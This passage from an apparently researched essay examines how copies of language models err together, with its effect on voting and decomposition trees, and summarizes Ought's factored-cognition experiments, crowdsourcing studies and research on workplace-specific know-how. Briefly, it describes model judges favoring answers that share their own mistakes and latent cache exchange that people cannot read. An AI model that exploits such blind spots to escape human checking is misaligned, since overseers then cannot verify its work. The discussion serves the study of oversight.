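*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) extended the idea to different models by training a small network to translate one model's cache for another. This was about 3 to 5% more accurate than exchanging text and 2.5 times as fast. But Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) pointed out in *Latent Cache Flow* that the method translates token by token, so both models need the same context, which cooperating agents usually don't have. Their adapter sends a summary of what the receiver is missing, and in early experiments it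 was 8.5 times as fast as exchanging text.

Exchanging caches improves speed a lot but accuracy only modestly, so text probably wasn't losing most of what mattered on these tasks. It also makes oversight harder, because a person can judge whether a subquestion written in English makes sense but can't read a cache, which is a large block of numbers.

### How many independent opinions?

Suppose five workers answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

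10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94

If five workers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which rests on the same reasoning, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as more independent voters are added, provided each is better than chance. If the five workers always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as one worker.

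Most real groups fall somewhere in between. Suppose n workers each estimate a quantity with error variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is r. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

while the average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 copies and r = 0.3, the effective number is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Adding more copies barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is also about 3.3.

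The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes. In a simple model, all copies give the same answer on 30% of questions and answer independently on the rest, and each copy is still right 80% of the time. The correlation is again 0.3. A vote among five copies is right about 90% of the time, and a vote among a huge number of copies is right 94% of the time, because every copy gives the same wrong answer on the other 6% of questions. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a similar floor on the error rate exists in another model of correlated votes whenever the correlation is above zero.

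### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture.

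Random guessing is a weak baseline, since a tempting wrong option would attract people too. These percentages also can't serve as r in the formula, because they leave out how often one model is wrong while the other is right.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. Their score therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

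(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It also accounts for which wrong answers the models favor and how much probability they give each one. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how strongly copies of a single model err together, which neither study above shows. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and measured each error in powers of ten. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. By the formula,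 thirty copies counted as 1.1 independent opinions. Averaging their answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the copies had been unbiased on each question, it would have fallen by at least 74%.

The copies didn't influence each other, and their errors on any given question were independent, but their answers were scattered around the wrong number. If a model typically answers 30,000 when the truth is 3,000, combining the answers of a hundred copies will give a number very close to 30,000. The models were fairly small and ran with extended "thinking" switched off, so the figure of 0.91 may not apply to the strongest current systems.

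*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another, for example whether it followed from it or contradicted it. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

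Two other studies compared errors across models. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked labels for online shopping with 21 combinations of model and prompt, which were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The table puts the results on a common scale by using the formula to calculate how many independent opinions ten opinions of each kind would equal.

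| Source | Whose errors | Average correlation | Worth of ten opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Copies of one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Different models | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Models from three companies | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| *SynthAVE* | Judges from the same model family | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| *SynthAVE* | Judges from different families | 0.34 | 2.5 |
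| Kohli | Nine models, seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Older research cited in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.7 to 5.3 |

The rows come from different tasks, and some are based on counts of wrong answers and others on how far off a number was. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies. The people in the human row answered different questions from those used in the other rows.

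Kohli also estimated that ten people would count as four to six independent voters on his tasks. But he defined the correct answer as whatever most of the human annotators had chosen, so a misconception that most of them held counted as correct rather than as a shared error. This definition probably makes human errors look more independent than they are.

### Slips and misconceptions

These findings seem to conflict with the success of a well-known technique, which is to run one model several times on the same problem and take the most common answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a 2023 result in which the technique raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points.

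This happens because voting corrects slips but not misconceptions. If a model can usually solve a problem but sometimes makes an arithmetic mistake, the runs that fail will tend to give different wrong answers, so the right answer will be the most common. But if the model learned a false rule or fact in training, most runs will give the same wrong answer.

Legal questions give examples of the second kind. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), voting over three identical calls on 30 legal decisions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point for each of four models. One of them, Gemini 3.5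 Flash, gave the same answer all twelve times on every decision, so voting could not change its accuracy.

Asking the copies to think differently did little to help in two sets of tests. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried it on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. With the usual prompt, the copies solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. With mixtures of prompts, which told some copies to start with small cases or to work backwards, they solved between 38 and 40. In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt left the effective number of votes almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step slightly reduced it. Fortuna and Bertalanič also let copies see each other's estimates and revise them. Two rounds of revision reduced the typical spread of answers by 93% but did not remove the error that the copies shared.

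Using different models has more effect, although how much is disputed. A second model makes different mistakes, but it also makes more of them if it is much weaker. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two diverse agents matched or beat 16 identical ones across seven benchmarks. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams made from each model alone. But none of their 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

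Choosing better among the attempts may be more promising than making them more diverse. The organizers of Nitarach's competition estimated that twenty attempts by his main model would include a correct answer on about 45 of the 50 problems, whereas his best vote got 42. Some correct answers were outvoted. A checker that substituted solutions back into the problem might recover some of them, though Nitarach didn't build one.

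### Errors that add up across subtasks

Workers in a decomposition tree mostly answer different questions rather than vote on the same one, but their shared tendencies still matter when their answers are combined. Suppose ten workers each estimate one factor in a product, and each is off by 5%. If the errors are equally likely to be high or low, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by about 16%. If all ten estimates are low, the product is 0.95¹⁰ of the true value, or about 40% too low.

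Fortuna and Bertalanič found this kind of tendency in all 15 of their models, which overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. They also tried splitting up the estimate by having a model list the factors and a program multiply them. This increased the average error by more than half an order of magnitude, and the share of answers that were off by a factor of more than 100 rose from 52% to 67%. Exact multiplication couldn't help when the model had chosen the wrong factors. But a single model call chose all the factors, so the experiment doesn't show how well separate workers would do with good subquestions.

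Checking has a similar weakness. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen 2.5 model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen 2.5 model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model). This bias can arise simply because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. In a tree where every worker is the same model, every checker has this problem.

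### Hanson's short-lived workers

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) works out in detail how an economy of copied workers might be organized. The workers are "ems", hypothetical computer emulations of particular human brains. A copy of an em starts with the same memories and habits as the original, but their experiences then diverge.

In Hanson's forecast, "spurs" do most of the work. A spur is a copy that an em makes of itself at the start of a working day, and it ends or retires by the end of that day. Many spur tasks take about an hour. Spurs reduce costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody learns from what they did, which is also a drawback of model calls. However, a spur starts with decades of memories, including everything its original knows about the project, so it resembles a forked session more than a call in a plain tree.

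Spurs would also allow forms of checking that people can't use. Suppose one em knows a secret and wants to convince another without revealing it. They could put two spurs into a sealed "safe", where the spurs look at the evidence and send out only a yes or no. A program could similarly show a confidential file to a forked model session, keep its one-word verdict and delete the rest. The reliability of the verdict would still depend on the model's judgment.

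Hanson expects even identical workers to need institutions to get along. He predicts that copies of one person will form "clans" with more trust than families have, and that favoritism within clans will be a bigger problem than family favoritism is today. He also expects good teams to combine different sources of information and styles of thinking. He told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that most ems (emulated people) would be copies of the best few hundred humans, which leaves some variety among workers even though copying is almost free. These forecasts assume that ems have human motives, and nobody has been able to test them.

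### Patel's automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) considers descendants of today's language models. He argues that people pay too much attention to how clever a single AI system might be and too little to what many copies could do together. He gives himself a 25% chance of being roughly right.

In Patel's example, Google replaces its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies review every change to the software and set the strategy for every product, and a central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what they have learned. The firm could also copy whole teams that worked well together, including their tacit knowledge. Expensive training would make sense because thousands of copies would share its cost, as with the protocols that Shah wanted to develop once and reuse.

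Patel expects copies to exchange internal states and suffer "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". The small gains in accuracy from exchanging caches so far fall far short of that. Patel also gives a reason to keep communicating in tokens, which is that compressing a thought into a short message may force the sender to work out what matters.

He thinks copying would end the principal-agent problem inside the firm, where employees may pursue aims other than their employer's. But he thinks the problem would get worse between the firm and its shareholders, because the AI workers would know everything and the shareholders almost nothing. A person who supervises a decomposition tree is in much the same position as the shareholders. Perfect agreement among the workers doesn't help that person if what they agree on is false.

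Patel foresees that a giant firm's plans could drift from reality, and he relies on profits and losses to correct them, but that correction can be slow. If one manager at Google misjudges what customers want, one product suffers, but if 30,000 copies share the misjudgment, every product may suffer before it shows up in the accounts.

### Human lessons when only the contexts differ

Much of the usual advice about building a team doesn't apply when the workers share the same weights. Every copy has the same broad pretrained knowledge, so dividing work by profession gains little. Dividing it by material can still help, since one copy can read an inspection report closely while another reads a budget. Patel also expects some specialized models, because complex skills may take a lot of resources to keep in every copy.

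The advice to seek diverse views still applies to identical copies, but only if they have different evidence. In the bridge example, worker A2 relied only on its training when it said that a repaired girder lasts about 15 years. Asking a hundred copies the same question would show how consistently the model gives that figure, but not whether the figure is right. A copy with the repair records of a similar bridge would be a real second source. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* also combined answers from three different versions of each request, but didn't establish any benefit from the extra calls that way either.

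Another copy can still catch slips, especially if it starts fresh, because a forked reviewer inherits the first worker's reasoning, including any wrong turns. But a fresh copy has the same misconceptions, so finding those takes a capable model with different training, a calculation, a measurement or a person who knows the subject. Unanimity among copies should also count for much less than it would in a committee.

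Consistent faults are easier to find and correct in a team of identical copies than in a human organization. A manager who discovers that one clerk misreads traffic sheets has learned little about the other clerks. But if a model call consistently misreads them, other calls with the same instructions probably will too, so testers can find the fault by studying a few calls and correct it with one change to their shared instructions.

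## Experiments that gave people short, isolated tasks

Researchers can easily impose the constraints of a model call on a group of people, except for identical weights. Each person gets a small piece of the task, little time and no memory of earlier work. If people then fail at something they can normally do, the failure suggests how much they usually rely on context. Ought tried this with a programming relay from September to November 2018.

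### Ten minutes per player

The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems usually solved by writing a short program. The first player received a puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes the player had to stop, and another player, who had seen none of the work, took over the document and the code. The relay ended when someone found the correct answer, which the website can confirm automatically. Ought set no rules about how to divide the work.

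According to Ought, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, for a total of about 47 hours. They solved four puzzles, or 10%. (A later count by the organizers put the figures at 103 players and 48 hours, with the same four puzzles solved.)

The organizers estimated that one of their players, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle. They concluded that the relay was probably less efficient, but they never had comparable players solve the same puzzles alone. The players' skill also varied a lot, and Ought acknowledged that some couldn't have solved the puzzles even if the work hadn't been split.

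The 10% figure may also make splitting look worse than it was. Players made about seven attempts per puzzle on average, or about 70 minutes of work. But fifteen of the puzzles had at most four attempts, or 40 minutes, and one person might well have failed in that time too.

Participants solved one puzzle, Prize Strings, in three turns. Thirteen attempts at another, A Scoop of Blancmange, led to an answer that was off by 0.00000001, which still counted as a failure.

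### The cost of catching up

One player later recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the puzzle and the notes took the whole ten minutes.

A simple formula shows how quickly this cost grows. Suppose each turn lasts T minutes and each player needs c of them to catch up. Only T − c minutes go to new work, so compared with uninterrupted work the relay takes longer by a factor of

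T / (T − c)

If players spend two minutes of each ten-minute turn catching up, the relay takes 1.25 times as long as it would if they needed no time to catch up. If catching up takes eight minutes, the relay takes five times as long, and if it takes all ten, no time is left for new work. Notes tend to grow as players add to them, which makes catching up slower, so a relay can begin well and then stall.

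The same player made the most progress when someone had left a small job that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. For example, in one puzzle about prime numbers, the job was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which was feasible in ten minutes.

Another Project Euler puzzle shows what makes such a handover possible. It asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Let p(n, k) be the number of ways to write n as a sum of numbers no larger than k. Each of these sums either includes k or doesn't, so

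p(n, k) = p(n, k − 1) + p(n − k, k)

and the answer to the puzzle is p(100, 99), which is 190,569,291. A player who found this rule could ask the next one to write a program that applies it, and the next player wouldn't need to see the puzzle at all. But someone has to find the rule first, and that requires thinking about the puzzle as a whole.

Mistakes were also hard to find. The longest relay had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but one faulty line of code survived to the last player. The program was so complicated that the error was hard to find in ten minutes. Ought noted that players who didn't know each other couldn't be confident that no one before them had introduced a bug. A player who spent a turn checking the code had no time to extend it.

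The players did get better at working this way. Ought found that they usually needed several attempts to realize that they should improve the next player's position rather than solve as much as possible themselves. Some began to mark which notes a newcomer could skip. Others spent turns tidying the document, restating the puzzle in simpler terms or writing tests for parts of the program. They learned these habits by playing repeatedly, and a stateless worker can't learn that way.

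### A reading test split into a tree

The relay was a chain, and each player could see all the notes. Ought also built Mosaic, a web application for testing trees, where participants saw one question at a time and could answer it or ask subquestions. Between seven and ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations took part in each of seven one-hour sessions. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds per piece of work.

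A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when divided into short, isolated tasks, and the participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought still thought they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but warned that the sessions probably hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

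Some of the difficulty came from the time limit. Ought concluded that 90-second limits made people frantic, and it became more optimistic about limiting text, for example to 400 characters in and out of each workspace. A strict time limit tests how people cope with both pressure and missing information, and only the missing information clearly carries over to model calls.

Participants also lacked agreed norms for using their time. Each could pass part of a time budget to the people answering subquestions, but they never settled whether someone with little use for the time should spend it or hand it back. Although they all wanted the group to succeed, they still had to work out how to share limited working time. Copies of an AI model dividing a fixed number of calls would have to do the same.

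### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought then turned to a task that may be easier to split. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes a test in which isolated people had to check an argument someone else had written, rather than produce an answer themselves.

An expert, which here means only someone who had read the whole text, wrote a claim about a film review by Roger Ebert. The claim had to be at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built the best case for it, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A different expert added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judges saw the main claim and had to assume that the subclaims were true, while others saw one subclaim and the quotations for and against it.

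At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. The analysis covered 49 full arguments, with 207 steps in total. For comparison, other participants judged the claim with no evidence, or with quotations but no subclaims.

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
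| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Isolated judges caught most false claims but also rejected more than half of the true ones. Adding a layer of subclaims hardly helped, and Ought said the results didn't show whether the two kinds of argument differed significantly.

The figures are also optimistic because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, picking those that accepted the most true claims while keeping errors among accepted claims below 20%. For the full arguments, the chosen rule practically let the most skeptical judge decide, since a step passed only if even that judge thought it more than about 23% likely to hold. A more ordinary rule, which required about three quarters of the judges to rate a step above 50%, was only 59% accurate. The chosen rule used the wide disagreement among judges about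 the same step, and copies of one model would provide fewer independent skeptical judgments.

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. It was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The review was actually about immature people in their twenties, but the evidence for this was scattered through the text and included a mention that one of them had graduated from college. The opposing expert could quote only 200 characters from a review that might run to 5,000. A judge who believed the claim had interpreted the evidence reasonably but hadn't received enough of it.

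Judges also missed gaps in the evidence. In one argument, the subclaims showed that a reviewer was glad a film was spreading despite a ban in China, but not that the reviewer was glad about its political message. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, so they had no way to point out the gap. Ought blamed overlooked gaps for eight of the nine false claims that passed under its more ordinary rule, and it proposed letting opponents make their own claims.

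Larger arguments would need much more reliable judgments. If each step of a sound argument has an independent 90% chance of passing, an argument with the average 4.2 steps passes about 64% of the time. Ought hoped that arguments with five layers would eventually work for whole collections of books. With the same number of subclaims per claim, a five-layer argument would have about 150 steps. A sound argument of that size would almost never pass at 90% per step, and would pass only 86% of the time even at 99.9% per step. More layers can make each step simpler, which might raise each step's chance of passing, but Ought hadn't yet shown this.

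Ought listed other weaknesses in the test. Its employees wrote the claims and knew the purpose of the experiment, and many participants judged several steps of the same argument. The results still support the limited conclusion that people who see one step each can do better than chance at checking a short argument.

### Workflows that workers can't change

Ought's experiments involved at most about a hundred people. Crowdsourcing platforms have hired far larger numbers of strangers for small paid tasks. Usually, a designer splits the job into steps in advance, and software hands each step to whoever is available. Many of these workers swap advice on forums, so they are less isolated than this setup implies.

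Sometimes researchers let the crowd do the splitting as well, which is closer to a decomposition tree. 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a page of study notes on a learning site, summarizes one attempt in which unsupervised workers mostly produced unsuitable plans or failed results. The most common failure was that the splitting never stopped. Some workers didn't know how small a subtask should be. Others lost track of the overall job and listed an earlier task as a new subtask, so the work looped. Christiano's readers had raised the same possibility for HCH, whose workers could forward a question forever. The crowd workers looped because they had lost context and couldn't see that someone had already asked the question.

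Even a sensible plan can become unsuitable as the work proceeds. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, examined how fixed workflows constrain complex work. 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021) describes workers who could identify a better option but couldn't switch to it because the workflow didn't allow the change. The workflow also encouraged them to think about their own step rather than the final product.

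In a fixed workflow, a worker may recognize a mistake and still have no way to act on it. Supplying more context doesn't help with this problem, but it does help when people don't know enough to recognize a mistake, as with the judges in Ought's film reviews.

1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists several proposed remedies. Workers could use a panic button to report that a task needs redesigning, and a project manager would handle these reports. Later workers could also send work back to an earlier stage. Workers would learn how the whole workflow fits together and what it assumes, so they could anticipate how their decisions affect later workers. Each remedy makes workers less isolated, and the panic button is a form of escalation.

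### How hired strangers changed the plan

The Stanford group had earlier organized online experts into "flash teams". *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2014) describes how these teams carried out linked tasks, with handoffs that software could manage. When the group tried flash teams on more open-ended projects, the teams kept failing because nobody could work out all the tasks beforehand. The group then built a system that let workers revise the plan as they went, and tested it on three projects (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, *Flash Organizations*, 2017).

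Each project had an outside leader, a budget and six weeks. A medical student wanted an app that ambulance crews could use to report injuries to the hospital while on their way there. A team of game makers wanted a storytelling card game, and a member of a technology lab at Accenture, a consulting firm, wanted a website for planning workshops. The leaders hired 93 people through the online marketplace Upwork. Automatic hiring took a median of about 14 minutes.

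The workers didn't know each other, so the system relied on defined roles, as film crews do. A sound recordist can work with an unfamiliar director because both know what a recordist does. Software called Foundry stored every role, team and task as a structure that workers could edit.

A marketer on the ambulance project used it to change his own team's work. The plan included a web page for hiring, and he realized that an overview of the app's features would be more useful. His colleagues agreed. In full, a change like this goes through the following steps:

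1. The worker makes a separate copy of the organization's current plan, including its roles, teams and tasks.
2. He edits the copy. Here, he would replace the hiring page with new tasks for designing and writing the overview. Foundry highlights every difference from the official plan.
3. If colleagues have changed the official plan in the meantime, he brings their changes into his copy.
4. He submits the result to the person one level above him. An alert appears in a chat channel that everyone in the organization can read, so people whose work the change would affect can object or suggest something else.
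5. The reviewer accepts or rejects the change. If two edits conflict, for example because one person has changed a task that another has deleted, the reviewer decides.
6. After approval, Foundry updates the official plan, hires anyone the new roles require and notifies the people concerned.

The marketer submitted four such changes. For a small adjustment, such as more time for a task, a worker could fill in a short form instead of copying the plan.

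In this procedure, lower-level workers propose ideas, and someone who can see more of the project decides. Workers in other branches could also read the proposal before anyone approved it, which they can't do in a plain tree.

Sometimes the goal changed. The medical student showed an early version of his app to local users and learned from their feedback that it also had to handle severe injuries. He sketched a new design, and his team leads added 15 tasks for it. No initial split could have included those tasks, because nobody knew yet that the project needed them.

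Across the three projects, Valentine and colleagues counted 639 completed tasks and 566 changes to the plans, almost one change per task. Team leads made 68% of the changes, project leaders 22% and ordinary workers 9%. (The paper's text swaps the last two figures, but its breakdown by project adds up to the ones given here.) The breakdown lists no changes by ordinary workers on the ambulance project, so the marketer presumably counted as a team lead. Most of the changes therefore came from people with some view of a whole team, even though everyone could propose them.

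All three projects finished on time, and outside experts judged the results acceptable. Together they cost about $89,000. But nobody ran the same projects with fixed workflows, so the failed pilots with flash teams are the only hint of how they would have gone that way.

The adaptability also had drawbacks. Some workers thought leaders changed course too often because they hadn't planned enough. Workers fixing small bugs stopped updating Foundry and coordinated directly with one another, because recording every repair took more effort than it was worth.

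These organizations also differed from Ought's trees in several ways. The median task took three hours, about 18 times as long as a turn in the relay. The workers had relevant skills and could chat with everyone. Leaders often rehired the same people, who brought knowledge of their earlier tasks. The projects show that strangers can do complex work if they can renegotiate it, but not how much of the success came from renegotiation rather than from longer tasks, shared conversation or repeated hiring.

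### How far the results apply to model calls

Supporters of decomposition trees can reasonably discount the relay. The players had no agreed protocol and few rounds to develop one, and Ought had deliberately picked tricky puzzles. Shah had predicted a more than 50-fold slowdown for one of the harder puzzles. At that rate, a puzzle that takes one person an hour would need more than 300 turns, which is more than the players took on all 40 puzzles together. So the relay was far too short to distinguish a very slow method from one that can't work at all.

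Shah still favored the approach because he expected better protocols and much larger trees to make up for the difficulty. Ought described its experiments as a way to learn how to run such tests, not as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition, and it planned to automate more of the work later. But if the failures are weak evidence about whether a large, well-organized tree would work, the case for such a tree needs other evidence.

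The relay does show that losing context slows people down considerably. But a language model can process in seconds the notes that took some players a whole turn to read. This brings c in the relay formula, and therefore the predicted slowdown, almost to zero. The delays measured in people therefore can't be used to estimate delays in model calls.

Reading quickly solves only part of the problem, however. A model call may read all the notes and still fail to identify which earlier attempt is worth retrying, or it may accept a faulty line because the notes describe that part as finished. The formula doesn't account for these failures because it assumes that someone who has caught up works as well as someone who was there from the start.

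Designers of LLM systems already borrow from crowdsourcing. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) analyzed 107 papers to see which crowdsourcing techniques can be used in chains of model calls. One technique is to give several workers the same job to get diverse responses. Human workers also bring different knowledge to the job, which copies of one model don't.

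The film reviews illustrate a problem that faster reading wouldn't solve. A model given only the words "rich kids" and "slumming brats" would have no more evidence about the characters' ages than Ought's judges had. It could avoid the mistake by reading the whole review, which fits easily into one call, but then there would be no reason to split the task. When material is too long for a single call, someone still has to choose what each worker sees, usually before anyone knows which details will matter.

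## Employment records and team experiments on the value of experience

The players in Ought's relay were new to every puzzle, so we can't tell from the results how much a longer history with the same work would have helped. Skilled people who change workplaces, or work at two in the same month, offer a comparison, because they take their general ability with them but leave behind whatever depended on the workplace. Any drop in their performance roughly measures what a model call lacks when it starts a subtask with only its training and a short prompt.

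### Know-how that a handover note leaves out

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was face recognition. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd of thousands, but they can't explain how in enough detail for a stranger to do the same. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. They usually acquire it through practice, often beside someone who already has it.

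In *Practice Cannot be Reduced to Theory*, Clancey (1995) goes further and argues that even the written part of a job is only a description of what people know. Employees improvise when they follow a company policy, as cooks do when they follow a recipe. He thinks a workplace would descend into anarchy if its staff followed the policies literally.

Clancey had worked in the research group behind MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that stored its knowledge as explicit rules. When a user asked how MYCIN had decided that a bacterium could live with or without oxygen, it printed the number of the rule it had applied and a score for the strength of the evidence. Clancey and his colleagues once believed that they could teach students and advise doctors by copying such rules from the computer's memory into people's memories. He later rejected this idea because it ignored how people make sense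 of a rule in a particular situation.

His criticism doesn't fully apply to language models, because nobody wrote their skills down as rules. A model can write a tactful letter of condolence without consulting a definition of tact, so it has something like tacit knowledge of things people often write about. But it lacks the tacit knowledge specific to one operating room or sales team, because very little of that was in its training text.

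### Surgeons with two operating rooms

It is hard to measure what a worker loses by changing jobs, because the worker also gets older and more experienced over the same period. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, avoided this problem by studying heart surgeons who operated at several hospitals during the same three months.

Their data covered every coronary bypass operation in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In a typical quarter, about 30% of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital. Most were contractors, while the anesthesiologists, nurses and technicians usually worked for a single hospital. A surgeon who worked at two hospitals therefore brought the same skills and training to different teams.

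Earlier research had found that surgeons who operate more often lose fewer patients. Huckman and Pisano divided each surgeon's operations in the previous quarter into those at the same hospital and those elsewhere. They then estimated the probability p that a patient would die in the hospital:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (operations here) + c × (operations elsewhere) + controls

The controls included the patient's age and other illnesses, and some versions of the model added the surgeon's and the hospital's earlier death rates. If practice were equally useful wherever the surgeon got it, b and c would be equal. In the simplest version, b was −0.0111 and c was −0.0007. Ten more operations at the same hospital were therefore associated with about 10% lower odds of death, and ten more at other hospitals with less than 1% lower odds, a reduction too small to distinguish from zero.

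Adding 18 operations at the same hospital (one standard deviation) lowered a typical patient's predicted risk from 1.8% to about 1.5%. The difference between b and c was statistically significant at the 3% level. Huckman and Pisano (2006) came to the same conclusion in the published version of the study, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*.

A surgeon's results could differ widely between hospitals. One surgeon lost one of his 143 patients (0.7%) at his main hospital and five of his 74 patients (6.8%) at another. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, his death rate was still five times as high at the second hospital. But six deaths are few, and the researchers picked him because the contrast was so stark, so the estimates from the whole sample are much better evidence.

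A busy surgeon might also do better at a hospital because she brings in a lot of money and can demand its best nurses. To test this, the researchers added each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations as a measure of influence. The benefit of local practice shrank from −0.0106 to −0.0084 per operation but remained statistically significant. The gap between local and outside practice was now significant only at the 13% level, so the evidence that familiarity matters apart from influence is only suggestive.

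The data also can't distinguish learning from fit. Some surgeons may suit a team from the first day and get more work there as a result. If so, months of experience with the team would explain less of the difference, and a model call would lose less by starting without that experience.

Huckman and Pisano estimated what would happen if every surgeon who split time between hospitals moved all operations to their main hospital. About 1,400 patients a year would change hospitals, and about 12 of roughly 600 deaths would be avoided. The effect on the whole state would be modest, but for a surgeon who divided operations 60/40, the death rate would fall by about a tenth.

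These surgeons had up to seven years of specialist training after medical school, and they could use all of it at both hospitals. The comparison measures what a few dozen recent operations add to that training, so it doesn't show that surgical skill is mostly local. The equivalent question for a model call is how much a few weeks on one project would add to what it learned in pretraining. The surgeons' records suggest that such an addition can matter even for experts.

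### Analysts who changed banks

Surgery depends more on physical teamwork than much office work does. Stock analysts' work seems closer to what model calls do, since analysts read documents, make forecasts and write reports. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They counted analysts as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked them among the best in an industry in its annual survey of professional money managers.

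Among Wall Street analysts who changed banks, 46% did poorly in the year after the move. Performance fell by about 20% on average and hadn't returned to its old level five years later, even though an analyst who changes banks usually stays in New York, covers the same industry and writes for the same clients. Of the people the researchers interviewed on Wall Street, 85% believed that an analyst's performance didn't depend on the employer.

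Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, looked at which moves did the damage:

| Type of move | What happened to performance |
|---|---|
| To a firm with weaker capabilities | One of the two largest declines |
| Alone, without teammates | One of the two largest declines |
| Between firms with equivalent capabilities | A decline that lasted two years |
| To a firm with better capabilities | No significant decline |
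| Together with teammates | No significant decline |

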